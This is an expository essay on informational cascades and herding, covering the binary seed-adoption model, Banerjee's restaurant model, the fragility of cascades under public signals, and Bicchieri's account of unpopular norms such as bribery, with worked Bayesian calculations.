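# Informational cascades and the persistence of unpopular norms

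## Learning from what others do, and norms their followers dislike

People often decide what to do by watching others. This is usually sensible, because other people know things. But if enough people do it, a whole group can settle on a choice that hardly anyone has checked. Economists call one version of this an informational cascade, in which it is optimal for a person to choose the same action whatever her own information is, because the choices she has seen outweigh it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used the idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* to explain conformity, mistaken customs and sudden fads. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri later applied it to unpopular norms, which most people in a group follow even though most privately dislike them.

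Suppose a diner in an unfamiliar town is choosing between two restaurants. One is better, and everyone eating out that evening would agree on which if they could try both. A hotel clerk, who is right more often than not, has recommended one of them. The diner also sees that one dining room is full and the other is empty. The full room is evidence about the food, so she may reasonably choose that restaurant even if the clerk recommended the empty one.

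A manager who thinks bribery is wrong may still bribe a public official to win a contract. He already knows his own opinion of bribery, so he can't learn that from others, but he doesn't know what his colleagues and competitors think of it. He sees them pay bribes, concludes that they accept the practice, and pays too. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) argues that such a businessman isn't simply irrational, because paying may be the best way to get what he wants, given what he believes about the others.

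So the diner is unsure how good the food is, while the manager is unsure what other people want. If the diner's crowd is wrong, everybody eats a worse dinner than they could have had. The manager and his colleagues, if they are wrong, are wrong about each other, and all of them already dislike what they are doing. News about the food would help the diner, but the manager needs to hear what his colleagues want.

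### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same arithmetic covers both cases. Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

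Suppose the diner has no idea which restaurant is better, so her odds on restaurant A are 1 to 1. A clerk who is right two times out of three names A. He would do that with probability 2/3 if A were better and 1/3 if B were better, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Her odds are now 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. If a second clerk, equally accurate and with his own sources, also names A, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If he names B, the odds return to 1 to 1. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that when tips are equally accurate, all that matters is how many more favor A than B.

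This works only if the second clerk has his own sources. If he repeats what the first clerk told him, he will name A whether or not A is better. His answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the diner's odds should stay at 2 to 1. Much of the theory of cascades is about this problem of working out whether the person you are watching acted on her own evidence or copied someone else.

The manager can do a similar calculation about his colleagues. Suppose either 70 percent of them approve of paying bribes or 70 percent disapprove. If people acted on their private views, a colleague picked at random would pay with probability 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. The majority's share of the group replaces the clerk's accuracy in the diner's calculation. The manager's own distaste is also evidence, since he is a member of the group, and it has a likelihood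 ratio of 3 to 7. After watching three colleagues pay, he should put about 84 percent on the hypothesis that most of them approve.

But suppose his colleagues would pay regardless of what they privately thought, because they are afraid of standing out. Then each payment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. The manager multiplied correctly but used the wrong ratios, so he is fairly confident of something that may well be false.

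### Private signals, cascades and herds

The clerk's tip is a private signal, which is evidence about the right choice that only one person sees. Its accuracy, *p*, is the probability that it points to the right choice, here 2/3. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people choose one after another, and each sees what everyone before her did but not their signals. The signals are independent once the truth is fixed. If A really is the better restaurant, one diner's wrong tip doesn't make the next diner's tip any more likely to be wrong.

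They formally define a person as being in a cascade if the person's action "does not depend on his private information signal". The test for a diner is whether she would have chosen the same restaurant if her tip had gone the other way. If so, she is in a cascade, even if her tip happened to agree with the crowd. The people behind her then learn nothing new from her choice, just as they would learn nothing new from the clerk who repeats what he heard. Her reasoning is rational even if she places no value on conformity, and the crowd she follows may be right.

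In a herd, everyone acts alike from some point on, whether or not they ignore their private signals. An observer can see a herd by watching what people do, but to establish that it is also a cascade, the observer would have to know what each person would have done with a different signal, which is much harder to find out.

In the simplest models a cascade always produces a herd, but Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that herds can be inevitable even in settings where cascades never arise. If tips vary in strength, and a diner occasionally gets one strong enough to outweigh any crowd, then every diner has a reason to consider her own tip, and nobody is in a cascade. But after some point, all the diners may still choose the same restaurant because none of them happens to get a tip strong enough to send her elsewhere. Each diner's choice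 still adds a little evidence, because a strong enough tip would have led her to choose differently.

The early papers use the words differently. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Banerjee used "herd behaviour" to mean doing what others are doing instead of using one's own information. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues treat this as essentially the same idea as a cascade, but prefer "cascade" because economists also use "herding" for several other things.

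### What earlier explanations of conformity left out

Social scientists already had explanations of why people act alike. Bikhchandani and colleagues counted four:

- **Sanctions.** The group punishes people who deviate. This can keep even a malevolent dictatorship in place.
- **Payoff externalities.** An action pays better the more people take it. Driving on the right is a good idea where everyone else does, and a video format can die out because too few people own the machine, even if it is the better format.
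- **A taste for conformity.** People like being like other people, and will jump on a bandwagon for something as arbitrary as bell-bottom jeans.
- **Communication.** People who have tried the alternatives tell the others which one is better.

The first three mechanisms can explain how a society gets stuck with something bad. But according to the 1992 paper, the conformity they predict is too rigid, since small shocks don't break it and it grows stronger the longer it lasts. Communication can't explain why large groups are so often wrong, because people who can share credible information without effort or expense should converge on the right answer.

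On this account, all four older theories fail to explain why mass behaviour is fragile, meaning that a small amount of new information can end it. Examples include the cohabitation of unmarried couples, which was a scandal in the 1950s but drew little comment by the 1980s, and the rejection of communism that began in Poland and spread quickly through Eastern Europe. The older theories do allow a small shock to have a large effect, but only if people already happen to be close to the borderline between two choices. Cascades offer a reason why they would be. A cascade starts as soon as the evidence from other people's choices is just strong enough to outweigh one private signal, and after that no more evidence accumulates, so the group normally stays near the borderline.

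I find the theoretical point stronger than the examples. -->

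## How rational people come to ignore their own information

The claim that a group tends to stop near the borderline comes from a model small enough to solve by hand. Bikhchandani and colleagues opened their 1992 analysis with this model, and it is still the standard starting point.

### The binary model

Suppose farmers decide, one after another, whether to adopt or reject a new kind of seed. Adopting it costs 1/2. The seed is worth either 1 or 0, the same for every farmer, and at the start the two values are equally likely. A farmer who thinks the seed is worth 1 with probability *q* expects to gain *q* − 1/2 by adopting it, so she adopts if *q* is above 1/2 and rejects if it is below. If *q* is exactly 1/2, she tosses a coin.

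Each farmer has tried a handful of the seed in a corner of her garden. The result is either high (H) or low (L), and it is correct with probability *p*, which is more than 1/2 and the same for everyone. The farmers decide in a fixed order that everyone knows. Each can see what those ahead of her planted in their fields, but not the results of their garden trials.

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the people at the front of the line names, which makes the reasoning easier to follow.

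Ann goes first and has only her own trial to go on, so she plants after an H and refuses after an L. Anyone who sees her field knows how her trial came out.

Bob goes second. Suppose Ann planted. If Bob's trial was also H, he plants. If it was L, the two results are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so he is back at even odds and tosses his coin.

Suppose Carol, who goes third, sees that both Ann and Bob planted. She knows Ann had an H. Bob probably had one too, but he may have had an L and a toss that favored planting. Suppose also that Carol's own trial is an L and *p* is 0.7. Ann's choice has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favor of the seed and Carol's trial has one of 3 to 7, so they cancel, leaving only Bob's choice. If the seed is good, he plants after Ann with probability 0.85 (0.7 for an H, plus half of the remaining 0.3). If the seed is bad, he does so with probability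 0.65. His choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 17 to 13. Carol should think the seed is good with probability 17/30, or about 57 percent, so she plants it despite her own trial.

This doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give Carol's probability for any accuracy *p* as (*p* + 1)/3, which is above 1/2 whenever *p* is. She would also have planted if her trial had been an H, so she is in a cascade.

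Dan, who is fourth, sees three planted fields, but he learns nothing from Carol's, because she would have planted whatever happened in her garden. His evidence is the same as hers, so he plants too, as does every farmer after him. If Ann and Bob had both refused, everyone after them would have refused for the same reason.

If Ann plants and Bob refuses, Bob must have had an L, since he would have planted after an H. Ann's H and Bob's L cancel, and everyone can see this. Carol is then in the position Ann was in, and Dan is in Bob's.

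### A lead of two

So a farmer needs to remember only *d*, the number of people who have adopted minus the number who have rejected, rather than the whole history.

| Lead of adoptions over rejections (*d*) | After a high signal | After a low signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | adopt | adopt |
| 1 | adopt | toss a coin |
| 0 | adopt | reject |
| −1 | toss a coin | reject |
| −2 or less | reject | reject |

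The Ohio State notes compare this to deuce in tennis. The score can go back and forth for a while, but eventually one side gets two points ahead and wins the game. The comparison also fits because the better player doesn't always win.

Whether the farmers adopt the seed can depend entirely on the order of the evidence. If the first four trials come out H, H, L, L, everyone plants the seed forever. If the same four results come out L, L, H, H, nobody ever plants it, even though the farmers as a group have the same information.

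Two matching choices are enough here because there are only two kinds of signal. With more kinds, as the survey points out, it may take a longer run. But fairly weak public evidence can still start a cascade.

### How soon a cascade starts, and how often it is wrong

After two people, there is no cascade only if they chose differently. For that to happen their signals must differ, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the second person's coin must come down on the side of her own signal, which has probability 1/2. Multiplying gives *p*(1 − *p*), or *p* − *p*². If they did choose differently, the next two people start afresh with the same chances. So the probability that no cascade has started after *n* people, where *n* is even, is

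(*p* − *p*²)^(*n*/2)

With *p* = 0.7, the chance that no cascade has started is 21 percent after two people, about 4 percent after four, and about 0.04 percent after ten. Weaker signals delay cascades only slightly. Because *p* − *p*² is never more than 1/4, the chance of reaching the eleventh person without a cascade is less than one in a thousand even when the signals are almost worthless.

The chance that the cascade is correct takes one more step. Suppose the seed really is good. The first two people both adopt if the first has an H, with probability *p*, and the second then has either an H or an L with a favorable toss, with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. The product is *p*(1 + *p*)/2. In the same way, they both reject with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. If they disagree, the process starts again, so in the long run only the relative size of these two numbers matters. The first divided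 by their sum is

probability of a correct cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

For *p* = 0.7, the first two people both choose correctly with probability 0.595, both choose wrongly with probability 0.195, and disagree with probability 0.21. Dividing 0.595 by 0.79, the probability that they agree, gives about 0.75. So a line of farmers whose trials are right 70 percent of the time will settle on the right answer about 75 percent of the time and on the wrong one about 25 percent, however long the line is.

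A newcomer who arrives during a cascade of planting and hasn't run a trial of her own should also be 75 percent confident in the seed, whether she sees two planted fields or two million. A trial of her own should raise her confidence to 88 percent if it was an H, or lower it to 57 percent if it was an L, so nobody in the crowd has grounds for being very sure.

The next table shows how the outcome varies with the accuracy of the signals. The last column, which uses a measure from the survey, shows how much better people late in the line do than if they relied on their own signal alone, as a fraction of the improvement they would get if they knew the truth.

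| Accuracy of one signal | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 43% | 4% |
| 60% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| 70% | 75% | 25% | 18% |
| 80% | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 90% | 94% | 6% | 40% |

The share rises toward one half as the signals approach perfect accuracy, but never reaches it. It is smallest when signals are weak, which is when people could learn most from pooling what they know.

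### What the same people could have learned

If the farmers could instead look into each other's gardens, each would go with the majority of the results so far, including her own. With *p* = 0.7, the majority result would be right about 92 percent of the time after 11 trials, about 97 percent after 21, and more than 99.9 percent after 101, so in the long run practically everyone would choose correctly.

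For any given sequence of trials and coin tosses, people in the two worlds behave identically until a cascade starts. After that, if farmers can see each other's trials, a farmer who follows the crowd against her own evidence still adds that evidence to what everyone knows, and a long enough run of bad results will change the crowd's choice. If they can see only what others planted, no one else learns of her bad result. Choices in that world are more uniform and much more often wrong.

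A thousand farmers have a thousand trials between them, easily enough to answer the question. But two people's choices typically determine the group's answer, and one of those two may have chosen by tossing a coin.

### Why a cascade eventually starts

The example has two values, two signals and a convenient cost, so one might suspect that the result is an accident of the set-up. Proposition 1 in the 1992 paper shows that it isn't. As the number of people grows, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one. The proposition covers any finite number of possible values and any finite number of signal levels, under these conditions:

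- **The same problem for everyone.** All the people face the same cost and the same true value. The value might turn out to be above the cost or below it.
- **Independent signals of limited strength.** Everyone's signal comes from the same distribution, independently once the truth is fixed, and every signal level is possible whatever the truth is. No single signal can settle the matter.
- **Higher signals are better news.** For any two neighboring signal levels, the higher one becomes relatively more likely, or at least no less likely, as the true value rises. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property.
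- **No long-run ties.** None of the possible values is exactly equal to the cost.

The proof assumes that no cascade has started for a very long time. Then each person so far has relied at least partly on her own signal, and her choice shows whether that signal was above or below some cutoff. A person far down the line sees so many of these choices that, by the law of large numbers, she can work out the true value with near certainty. But her own signal has limited strength, so once she is certain enough, she will make the same choice whatever it is, which starts a cascade. The next person learns nothing from her choice and has the same kind of signal, so she makes the same choice too.

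The last condition rules out the case where the value exactly equals the cost. In that case, people would gradually learn that it hardly matters what they do, and then even a weak signal could always tip them one way or the other. A cascade might never start, though nobody would lose anything as a result. The limit on signal strength matters more, because without it a herd can form with no cascade, as in Smith and Sørensen's example.

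The proof establishes only the latest point at which a cascade could plausibly begin, when people have practically discovered the truth before they ignore their own signals. According to a footnote in the 1992 paper, the actual cascade will often have started much earlier, on little evidence, and may well be wrong.

### Nobody is paid to be informative

Everyone in this story chooses rationally. Carol follows Ann and Bob because that gives her a 57 percent chance of being right, while following her own L would give her a 43 percent chance.

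But her choice also affects the people behind her. If she acted on her own trial, they would learn how it came out. That would help them a lot, but she would gain nothing from it. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, a harm or benefit to other people that the person causing it has no reason to take into account.

Banerjee illustrates this with 100 diners and two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is the better one. Then 99 of the diners get tips that favor B, and one, who happens to choose first, gets a tip that favors A and goes there. The second diner has a tip for B, which cancels the first diner's tip for A, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All 100 end up at A, even though their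 tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second diner had been someone who always follows her own tip, she would have gone to B. The third would have inferred that the second had a tip for B, combined it with her own, and gone there too. Everyone after her would have done the same, so one slightly unreasonable diner would have led 98 others to the better restaurant.

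The seed farmers have a remedy that requires even less sacrifice. Bob tosses a coin when his L conflicts with Ann's H because he is indifferent, so he would lose nothing by following his own trial instead. In an appendix to their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the effect, using an idea from Bernardo and Welch's model of an overconfident person who trusts her own signal a little too much. With *p* = 0.7, the chance of a correct cascade rises from 75 percent to about 81 percent if Bob follows his own trial, and to about 84 percent if everyone who is indifferent follows their own signal.

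The exact figure of 25 percent for wrong cascades therefore depends partly on the coin flip. The basic problem remains without it, since a group that could be right almost all the time would still be wrong about one time in six.

A group could do better still if its first members decided independently. Suppose that the first 11 farmers in a line of 1,000 decide without seeing anyone else's field, and that everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. Each of those 11 is right 70 percent of the time. The other 989 can see 11 independent choices, so they are right at least 92 percent of the time. On average about 920 farmers choose correctly, compared with about 750 if everyone can watch from the start.

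Requiring the first few people to act on their own information alone would hurt only them, and only slightly. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in line might all agree to such a rule. For the same reason, the 1992 cascade paper recommends that a patient who wants a second opinion consider not telling the second doctor what the first one said.

Rewards can also help if they favor people who find the right answer first. Patents and academic credit work somewhat like this. But Banerjee finds that a good deal of herding remains if the prize for being first is only moderately larger than the prize for being right. It is also hard to see who would reward the first diner to discover a good restaurant.

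### Banerjee's version

Banerjee reached similar conclusions in the same year with a rather different model. He uses two restaurants as an illustration, but the model has a continuous range of options, such as all the points on a line. Exactly one option yields a reward, so a near miss is worth nothing. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal is right with probability β. A wrong signal is a random point on the line.

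The probability that two people independently arrive at the same wrong point is therefore zero, so if your own signal matches a choice that someone has already made, you can be sure it is right. Without such a match, you are soon better off following others. If the first person has a signal and the second chooses the same point, the third will choose it too, whatever her own signal is, even though the second may have had no signal and merely copied the first.

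The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people there are, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the people have signals and half of the signals are right, this comes to one in three. If the same people had chosen without watching each other, about a quarter would have found the right option, and in a large group someone almost certainly would have. This failure is in a way worse than the one in the binary model, because Banerjee's crowd may never try the right option at all, whereas farmers who wrongly reject a good seed at least know that it exists.

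Herding in Banerjee's model depends on the all-or-nothing payoff. If people got more for coming closer to the right choice, each would shift her choice a little toward her own signal, and those behind her could infer that signal. Banerjee shows that in a standard model of that kind, choices converge on the truth. Both 1992 models therefore need actions to be coarser than the information behind them. In the binary model, they are coarser because people can only adopt or reject.

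### Who goes first

So far everyone's signal has been equally good. If the first person knows a little more than the others, the group does worse, not better.

Suppose that Ann's trial is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time. Bob now follows Ann whatever his own trial shows, because her evidence is better than his when they disagree, and he doesn't need to flip a coin. The cascade therefore starts with the second person, and the whole group is right as often as Ann, 71 percent of the time.

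Suppose that Ann's trial is right only 69 percent of the time. Bob's is slightly more accurate, so he always acts on it, and Carol can see two independent results. The same arithmetic gives a long-run accuracy of about 80 percent. Making Ann's trial two percentage points less accurate has therefore made nearly everyone after her nine percentage points more accurate.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like the better-informed Ann fashion leaders, and think they are likely to go first. If everyone can wait to see what others do but loses something by waiting, the person with the least to learn from others has the least reason to wait. Someone who wants to introduce a better sanitary method in a village should therefore focus on persuading the early, well-informed leaders, since the rest may follow. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues give Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign, which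 concentrated on the early Iowa caucus, as a possible example from politics. Southern states later arranged to hold their primaries on the same day, in part to reduce the influence of the states that vote first.

The first mover decides everything because the model has only two kinds of signal, and the 1992 paper acknowledges that this is often unrealistic. With richer signals, she would probably have a disproportionate influence, but not a complete one.

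If experts do harm by going first, it may be better for them to go last. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, are said to have voted in reverse order of seniority, and some present-day courts, such as those of the US Navy, do something similar.

The rabbinic rule applied only to capital cases, which 23 judges tried. According to the Mishnah, an early code of rabbinic law, in Danby's (1919) translation *Tractate Sanhedrin*, the court began with the judges sitting at the side in those cases. In ordinary cases, which three judges tried, it asked the eldest first. In a related passage from the Tosefta, a companion collection, reproduced by Sacred Texts, the judges at the side are the junior members, and the court starts with them so that their opinion does not rest on someone else's. There was at least one exception to the limit on capital cases.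 According to a Talmud passage in Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36*, every vote in the court of Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi began from the side benches because people held him in such high esteem.

Having junior judges vote first seems to fit the theory of informational cascades, but deference could also explain the rule. A junior judge who privately thinks a senior colleague is wrong may prefer not to say so, and voting first spares him the embarrassment of openly disagreeing.

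Judges also differ from farmers in that they all share one verdict, so each cares how the others vote. A single vote matters only if the rest are evenly divided. The survey describes two results for such votes. Dekel and Piccione found equilibria in which everyone votes on her own information as if the others were tied, so the order of voting makes no difference. Ali and Kartik found another equilibrium in which people follow their own signals until one side is two votes ahead, and then everyone votes with the leading side, as in the binary model.

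Where cascades occur, having people vote from least to most expert only partly prevents them. Cascades still tend to form quickly unless each later person knows more than everyone before her combined. A senior judge who votes after 22 colleagues may well be wiser than any one of them, but she would have to be wiser than all of them put together.

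## What breaks a cascade, and what keeps one from forming

Suppose Ann and Bob planted the new seed and a million other farmers have since followed them. Only the first two choices provide evidence about the seed, so a little contrary evidence can outweigh them.

### One weak report against a million farmers

An agricultural station now publishes a bad result from its own trial. The station's trial is right 60 percent of the time, so it is less reliable than any farmer's, which is right 70 percent of the time. Before the report, a farmer whose own trial gave an L put the odds at 17 to 13 in favor of the seed. The report has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 3, which brings her odds to 34 to 39, so she doesn't plant. A farmer with an H still does. The cascade ends because farmers are acting on their own trials again.

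Bikhchandani and colleagues state in their 1992 paper (Result 3) that a public signal can end a cascade, however long it has lasted, even if the signal is less informative than one person's private signal. In the binary model, the public signal has to be right with a probability above (1 + *p*)/3, regardless of how many farmers have joined. This is also how confident Carol was in the seed after her bad trial. For *p* = 0.7, it is about 57 percent.

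Ending the cascade doesn't always change what people do. If the next farmer has an H, she plants and the planting cascade resumes. If she and the farmer after her both have an L, both refuse and a refusing cascade begins. If she refuses and the next one plants, their choices cancel and the farmers are back where they were just after the report. After the station's bad result, the farmers switch to refusing with probability 62 percent if the seed is bad and 11 percent if it is good, so the report is much more likely to overturn a mistaken cascade than a correct one.

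A well-informed latecomer can also break a cascade. The crowd is right 75 percent of the time, so a farmer whose own trial is right 80 percent of the time will follow her trial. If the others know how accurate her trial is, they will learn something from her field.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give two examples involving hybrid corn. Iowa farmers waited an average of nine years between hearing of it and planting it. This might have been a rejection cascade that ended when better information arrived, but farmers who wanted to see plenty of harvests first would also have waited. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers using the hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 because people decided it tasted worse. They had eaten it by then, so their own experience may be enough to explain the reversal.

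### How much public information is enough

If public signals keep arriving, people eventually settle on the right choice, because each signal adds evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's behavior. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this only moderate grounds for optimism, since it may take a very long time.

They also simulated a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75 percent of the time. Before each choice, there is a small chance that everyone sees one extra signal of the same accuracy.

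| Public signals expected per 1,000 people | Chance that the 1,000th person is in the correct cascade |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 98% |

Public signals help the groups that receive them more than the middle row suggests. With an average of one signal per 1,000 people, about 37 percent of groups get none, so the whole improvement comes from the rest. A single signal helps this much because it can make people act on their own evidence again for a while, and people who choose later learn from those choices. With ten signals, the crowd's choice also rests on more evidence. Even when private signals are right only 65 percent of the time, good signals outnumber bad ones by an average of 4.6 among those that people can infer. Without public signals, the lead can't exceed two.

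The signals have to be new, however. If the station prints the same result every week, the farmers should count it only once. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) applies this to people who see the same AI credibility rating and judge an online story one after another. The rating shifts the group's odds once, at the start, and adds nothing when the next person sees it. A strong enough rating would put even the first person in a cascade.

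### Why an early report can do harm

Suppose the station publishes a result before Ann has planted anything, and that it is right 71 percent of the time. Because the result is slightly more reliable than any one farmer's own information, everyone follows it, including Ann. Ann and Bob are then right 71 percent of the time instead of 70. Everyone from Carol on does worse than they would have without the report, and farmers far down the line are right 71 percent of the time instead of 75.

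The original example in the 1992 paper uses a public report that is right only 51 percent of the time. Private signals can be low, medium or high, and adopting costs 0.555. Without the report, the first person adopts after a medium signal, because the expected value is then 0.560. If she rejects, the second person can infer that her signal was low. An unfavorable report lowers the expected value after a medium signal to 0.550, so the first person rejects after either a low or a medium signal, and the second person can no longer tell which she had. The second person's expected gain falls from 0.0425 to about 0.031, even though the report gives her an extra piece of evidence.

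Once a cascade has started, a report can't do this kind of damage, because people's choices no longer contain any information to lose. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone then welcomes public information if all private signals are equally accurate. So the station's 71 percent report does harm if it comes out before Ann decides but helps if it comes out after Carol does. A report that was right 90 percent of the time would help whenever it came out, because everyone could follow it and do better than they would in the cascade.

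The paper warns that public health authorities who rush out weak findings may do more harm than good. Early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol made it suddenly popular, a second study ended the fad, and a third found that it was moderately effective after all. The warning doesn't apply to evidence as strong as that on smoking.

### Fads

A cascade can also end merely because circumstances might have changed. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, signals are right 90 percent of the time and 100 people have already chosen. Just before the 101st person chooses, there is a 10 percent chance that the value of adopting is redrawn, with good and bad equally likely, so the right choice changes with probability 5 percent. Nobody learns whether a redraw happened.

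Suppose everyone has been adopting. The crowd was right with probability 94 percent, but the possible new draw lowers this to just under 90 percent. Person 101's own signal is now slightly better evidence than the crowd's choices. If her signal is L, she estimates a 48.8 percent chance that adopting is right, so she rejects. If person 102 also has an L, he rejects too, and everyone after him does the same. The chance of two Ls in a row is 9.35 percent, nearly twice the chance that the right choice has changed. Longer sequences, such as L, H, L, L, can also cause this reversal and bring its total probability to about 10.3 percent. If people could see each other's signals, behavior would change only about 5 percent of the time.

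Most of these shifts are improvements, although the paper describes them as seemingly whimsical. Of the 10.3 percentage points, about five come from groups correcting a choice that had been wrong all along, another four from groups responding to a real change, and only about one from groups abandoning the right choice.

The example also depends on how accurate the signals are. If they are right 90 percent of the time, the chance of a new draw has to be above 9 percent to break the cascade, so 10 percent is barely enough. If they are right 70 percent of the time, the chance has to be above 21 percent. This threshold matters less if the right choice could change at any time, because small doubts then add up. According to Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, as reported in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades still form in that case if changes are rare enough, but all are temporary.

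### People who ignore the crowd

A few people who don't reason like the rest can have the same effect as public reports. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied a line of people who each have some chance of following only their own signal. Nobody knows which of the others did so, but everyone knows how likely it was.

In a planting cascade, anyone who refuses must be one of these independent farmers and must have had an L. Of the independent farmers, 70 percent refuse if the seed is bad and 30 percent refuse if it is good. Later farmers can therefore judge whether the crowd is right by how often someone refuses.

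The group needs few people who act independently. Too many would add too many mistakes of their own, but if they become rare too quickly, there will be a last one, and a wrong cascade after that will never end. Peres and colleagues prove that it is best for person number *t* to act independently with probability *c*/*t*, where *c* depends on the accuracy of the signals. For signals that are right 70 percent of the time, their formula gives a *c* of about 24. Roughly the first two dozen people then act independently, as do about 110 of the first 1,000 and only about 280 of the first million. The chance that person *t* is wrong falls toward zero, and is about 7/*t* once *t* is large.

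Mild overconfidence isn't enough to ensure that a wrong cascade ends. Peres and colleagues point out that in Bernardo and Welch's model, a wrong cascade can last forever unless the overconfident people disregard the crowd completely.

Conversation can correct a wrong cascade, depending on what people learn from each other. In one version of the binary model described in the survey, each person learns the private signal of the one just ahead of her, and wrong cascades still occur and last forever. Yet *Social Learning with Questions* (Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian, 2018) showed that asking that person one yes-or-no question can be enough for the group to learn the truth. The question has to come from a guidebook that everyone knows. During a cascade, people use their questions to pass down the line whether a certain number of farmers in a row had signals favoring the crowd's choice. Such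 runs are less common when the crowd is wrong, so if none turns up for long enough, someone has a reason to break away.

This takes very little information but a lot of cooperation. Many people have to ask questions whose answers don't help them, and everyone has to answer truthfully. I read it as showing what is possible, not how neighbors talk.

### Learning that slows down without stopping

In the binary model, learning stops as soon as a cascade begins. Under other assumptions, learning only slows, and under some of those the group can reach the truth.

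One such assumption is that people can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, each person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the square of the distance between her number and the truth. Her best choice is the probability she assigns to the truth being 1. If every number is available, her choice reveals her signal, as it would in Banerjee's model if near misses were rewarded. According to the survey, Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades are always possible if there are gaps between the available actions.

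Adding a few options doesn't necessarily prevent a cascade. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, someone who must choose 0 or 1 follows her signal and loses 0.3 on average. If she can also choose 1/2, she loses only 0.25 by choosing it, so she does so whatever her signal is. Everyone after her does the same, and the group learns nothing. Five evenly spaced options work much better, because she chooses 0.75 after one signal and 0.25 after the other, which reveals her signal. But if signals are right only 51 percent of the time, even 49 options are no better than three, because the option just above 0.5 is about 0.521, and a belief of 0.51 is slightly closer to 0.5.

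Many choices don't have anything in between, of course. A voter has to pick one candidate, and a couple can't have half a child.

Stronger private signals can also help people learn the truth. As the survey explains, Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that people with the same tastes eventually learn it if and only if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. Suppose a signal is a number *s* between 0 and 1. If its likelihood ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*), the ratio grows without limit as *s* approaches 1, so a strong enough signal can outweigh any crowd. If the ratio is (1/2 + *s*)/(3/2 − *s*), it never exceeds 3. Then, once the evidence from earlier choices favors one side by more than 3 to 1, nobody's signal can outweigh it.

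When signals are limited in strength but can take a continuous range of values, the group may end up in what Smith and Sørensen call a limit cascade. Each person would still depart from the crowd if her signal were extreme enough, but the signals that would make her do so become increasingly rare. Each choice adds less evidence than the one before, and the total never amounts to certainty, so the crowd may stay wrong forever even though learning never stops.

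Even when there is no limit on how strong signals can be, the group may take a very long time to settle on the right choice. The survey reports a result by Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz that the expected time until the last wrong choice can be finite or infinite, depending on how rare very strong signals are. It can be infinite even though the wrong choices are certain to stop eventually.

This makes the theoretical distinction hard to apply. No amount of data can show whether extremely rare, extremely strong signals exist, and someone watching a village for 20 years couldn't tell whether learning had stopped or was just very slow. The survey treats the choice between the two kinds of signal as largely a matter of convenience. That seems right to me for practical purposes, since a correction that takes centuries won't help anyone planting the wrong seed now.

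### Costly information and differing tastes

Suppose each farmer now has to pay a small amount to run a trial, which so far has been free. Ann pays if the price is low enough. Bob doesn't, because a result that agreed with Ann's choice wouldn't change what he did, and one that disagreed would only leave him indifferent. Nobody behind him pays either, so the whole line relies on Ann's trial and is right 70 percent of the time.

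Even with unlimited signals, the group learns the truth only if there are always people who can get information at a cost as close to zero as you like. This result holds in each of the several models covered in the survey. As the crowd becomes more reliable, people gain less from checking for themselves, and eventually checking isn't worth even a small cost.

The group can even do worse than its members would have done alone. Suppose trials are costly and people see earlier choices imperfectly, for instance from across a field. They may still copy what they think Ann did to save the cost of a trial. They are then right less often than if each had run her own trial, though each still thinks the saving is worth it.

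Making people spend some effort to see what others chose has the opposite effect. The first few people won't bother, and will use their own signals. Their choices then contain so much information that looking is worth the effort for later people. If looking takes too much effort, though, nobody does it, and there is no social learning.

Differences in taste make other people's choices harder to interpret. Suppose one of two restaurants is quiet and the other lively, but nobody is sure which is which. Half the diners want the quiet one and half want the lively one, and you can't tell which diners want which. A diner picked at random is then equally likely to go to either restaurant, whichever one is quiet, so you can't learn anything about the restaurants from her choice, however good her information is. Since the same is true of every diner, nobody learns from anyone else's choice and no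 herd forms.

Smith and Sørensen call a more general version of this "confounded learning". Beliefs settle at a point where the choices of the different types balance, so the history of choices is inconclusive and people keep splitting between the two actions. Unlike in a cascade, where choices contain no information because people ignore their signals, people still use their signals here, but an observer can't separate the effect of signals from that of tastes.

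A wide enough range of tastes can keep a cascade from forming. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers found that people can learn the truth if private tastes vary continuously and by more than the common value does. Some people are then always close to indifferent, so their private signals decide what they do, and others can keep learning from their choices.

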